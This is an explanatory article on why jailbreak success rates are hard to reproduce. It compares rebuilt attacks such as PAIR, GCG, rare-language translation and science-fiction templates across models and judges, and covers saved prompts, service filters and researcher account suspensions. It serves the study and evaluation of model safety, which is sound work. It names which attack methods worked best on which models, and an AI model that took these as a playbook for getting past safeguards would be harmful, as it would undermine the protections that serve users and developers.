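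By those rates, 18 of the 30 rebuilt attacks came within five percentage points of the published figure, and six differed from it by more than ten. Fourteen rates were higher than published, 14 were lower and two were the same. The two matches were at 96% and 100%, at or near the maximum, where a faithful copy is hard to tell from a stronger attack.

The overall average combines attacks that the agents built with the original code and attacks they built from the paper alone. The eight without code fell short of the published success rates by 4.5 points on average, while the 22 with code exceeded them by 2. In a separate test, the agents built five attacks both with and without the code. Having the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. The papers reported 77.0%. The researchers chose some of the five because they had exceeded the published rates, so the 86.3% is probably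 not typical. Still, papers seem to leave out details that matter, such as default settings and the rules for retrying a failed request.

The average is also small because the system investigated scores that were too low but not those that were too high. If a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, another agent looked for the cause and tried to fix it. This happened with six attacks, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these repairs, the mean deviation would have been about −1.5 points instead of +0.26.

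A rebuilt attack that exceeds its published result has also failed to reproduce it. SATA-MLM gained 20 points partly because the agents had given it stronger retries, which made it a better attack than the one in the paper.

Some of the gaps may be due to chance. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n requests, two honest runs of the same program differ with a standard deviation of at most

√( 2p(1 − p)/n )

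provided that the requests are the same and their outcomes are independent. The published rates average 84%. With 50 requests, a common test size, the limit is about seven points, so chance could produce many of the five-point gaps but is unlikely to explain one of 20. Only repeated runs of both versions could separate chance from errors in the rebuilding.

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the copies were faithful by comparing four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand. They found no change to the central method, but one of the four had still scored 13.5 points above the published result. They noted that this copy used a fixed temperature, while the original drew a new one for each call, but nobody tested whether that caused the difference.

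### Thirty attacks under one protocol

The researchers then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests from AdvBench and GPT-4o as the only judge. Some models resisted nearly every attack but failed badly on one or two:

| Target | Average success rate | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

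Half the attacks never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%. An evaluator who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have a 69% chance of missing both. Fang and colleagues recommend a small but varied set of attacks, and this result shows that evaluators need to choose that set carefully.

The attack that had a 94% success rate on GPT-5.1 had a 100% rate on Qwen3-14B and a 0% rate on GPT-OSS-120B. A team that repeats an attack on a different model may therefore get a very different rate even if it makes no mistakes.

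Attacks that learn from the target's replies had the highest average success rate of any search type, 60.3%. On GPT-5.1, however, they averaged 26.8%, while attacks that try many random variants averaged 50.9%. The 50.9% average comes from only five attacks, and two of them are versions of the same method, with rates of 90% and 94%. If all five count equally, the other three average about 23.5%. The reversal is therefore better explained by one unusually effective method than by feedback being less useful.

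Each attack kept the budget from its own paper, so the single protocol does not equalise effort. PAIR and GTA used far more tokens per request than most other attacks. The rates are therefore fair for comparing one attack across targets but less reliable for ranking the attacks.

### Why an adaptive search is hard to rerun

In an adaptive search, one different word in an early reply can change what the attacker tries next. Fixing the random seed helps when researchers run every model themselves, but it may not help with a commercial service. GPT-4, for example, can give different outputs even with a fixed seed.

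The attacker model and the judge are also part of the instrument. PAIR's designers ran it twice on the same 100 behaviours, once for their own paper and once with other researchers for *JailbreakBench*. Both tests used Mixtral as the attacker and up to 90 queries:

| Target | PAIR paper | *JailbreakBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 71% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 34% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 0% |

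The final judge changed from Llama Guard to Llama 3 70B, and the versions of the GPT models may have differed. Llama Guard misses many jailbreaks, which could explain why GPT-3.5's rate rose by 20 points but not why Vicuna's fell by 19. Because several parts changed at once, the contribution of each is unknown.

Even a careful evaluator may be unable to repeat a result on a closed model, because its owner can update or withdraw it. He and Li ran their main tests in May 2026 and later tried four older attacks on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. All four scored 0% on 50 requests. For two of them, the service's filters blocked the long prompts before they reached the model, so those scores don't measure the model's own refusals. He and Li's new attack still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but much less often than on the earlier models.

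*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models with a single judge and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model. A low rate in a later test may therefore reflect a safer model, so it does not by itself cast doubt on the original result.

### What saved prompts can and cannot preserve

*JailbreakBench* requires anyone who enters an attack to submit the prompts the attack found. The public record also includes the target's replies, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Other researchers can send the same prompts again, or score the old replies with a better judge, without repeating the search.

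Chao and colleagues also wanted a judge that would not change, so they chose Llama 3 70B, whose weights are public, over GPT-4, which OpenAI can alter. On 300 examples, Llama agreed with the experts' majority verdict 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. To keep entrants from tuning attacks to the judge's weaknesses, they barred them from using it during their searches. Running an open model through a cloud service instead of locally changed success rates by at most three percentage points, so the benchmark's results for open models can be repeated almost exactly.

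GCG suffixes developed on Vicuna initially worked on 47% of behaviours on GPT-3.5. The rate fell to about 5% after the researchers released the saved prompts, probably because OpenAI had patched the weakness. The benchmark specified the GPT-3.5 version by date, so naming a closed model's version may not be enough to keep the whole system unchanged.

Fixed templates also become less effective over time. The human-written template that beat PAIR on Vicuna failed on every behaviour with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had blocked it because it was so well known. With standard sets such as those of MLCommons and FAR.AI, an evaluator can send identical prompts to two models on the same day, but cannot test last year's version of a closed model if it is no longer available.

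Replaying old prompts can also make a defence look stronger than it is. PAIR succeeded on 71% of behaviours on undefended GPT-3.5, but its saved prompts worked on only 5% when Chao and colleagues added SmoothLLM, a defence that checks randomly altered copies of each prompt. PAIR had no chance to adapt to SmoothLLM, so they treat such results as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Publishing prompts is risky because anyone can copy them. Chao and colleagues defend publishing them, arguing that most attack code is already public, that people can find most of the harmful information with a search engine, and that developers can train models on the prompts. Limbach and colleagues plan to release IHO's code and trained attackers but not its prompts, because using a finished prompt takes no skill or computing power. Others will be able to rerun IHO's search, but not to check the particular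 prompts behind its published rates.

### Eight attacks, three judges and no repeat runs

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues examined how much a published rate depends on the test around the attack. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests. Three judges then scored the results: a simple check for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and Qwen3 30B following StrongREJECT's scoring guide. The table gives the success rates for four of the attacks, averaged over the three targets:

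| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Science-fiction template | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it, and 31 had only translated the request back into English. A team could therefore reproduce the 96% exactly without showing that the attack works.

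The Qwen3 judge's ranking is also uncertain. The same model wrote the persuasive prompts that it later ranked first, and it gave the top score to all 50 of Vicuna's replies to those prompts. Nobody had checked the judge's accuracy in this setting.

The study also shows how easily an attack's design can change while its name stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues' version of PAIR allowed nine target replies per request instead of 90 and used a different attacker. They say they did not mean to reproduce the original scores. A reader who compared only the names and scores could mistake the effect of a smaller budget for a failed replication.

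They propose a minimum record that would let others check and repeat a test. It includes:

- the exact requests, model versions, random seeds and generation settings;
- every prompt and reply in order, with failed calls and retries;
- the judge's version, instructions and scoring code;
- the results of several complete runs.

Their own study does not meet this standard. They ran the full experiment only once, so they do not claim that the differences are statistically significant. In a follow-up they sent each request 100 times, but this measures how much one model's replies vary, not how much a whole search varies. They also could not fully establish which replies each judge had received. The thesis behind the paper did not record this, and its formula for the StrongREJECT score left out a rescaling step.

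### When a test gets the tester suspended

A complete record of an attack is of little use to a researcher who cannot query the target model. OpenAI suspended Limbach and colleagues' account during early experiments, although they had a research grant that gave them access for red teaming. They did not test Anthropic's models "for similar reasons." *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models, partly because they change without notice and harmful queries often led to suspensions. It adds that interrupting an experiment can bias the results, since the attacks that finish may differ from those that don't.

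Companies have reason to enforce their rules because a researcher's search looks much like a criminal's in their logs. The UK AI Security Institute recommends watching for such patterns across requests, so suspending accounts is part of the defence. If a company exempts a researcher's account, the test gives a clearer view of the model but no longer measures the system that an ordinary attacker faces.

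According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic supports publication in its disclosure policy but asks researchers to coordinate the timing, to "prevent potential harm to our services, customers and other parties." It also limits researchers to doing only what is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. For jailbreaks, this would allow one successful prompt but not the thousands of queries needed to measure a success rate.

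Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* suggests a less worthy motive, saying that few companies support outside testers "for fear of exposing flaws in their products". It also summarises a 2024 review which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for third-party research.

Researchers now have some legal protection. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. However, the legal chief of HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, told CyberScoop that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers and to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service, but it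 covers only that company's own systems. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the scheme.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that safe harbours protect researchers from account suspension as well as lawsuits, if they follow agreed rules. A promise not to sue would not have restored the Munich team's account. Companies could add protection from suspension to their contracts without waiting for a new law.

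OpenAI also runs a network of outside red-teamers, but it selects the members and commissions the work, and some take part for only five to ten hours a year. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to giving outside evaluators employee-level access. This should let a chosen evaluator finish a long search without losing its account. Other teams could rerun that search only if the company gave them the same access.
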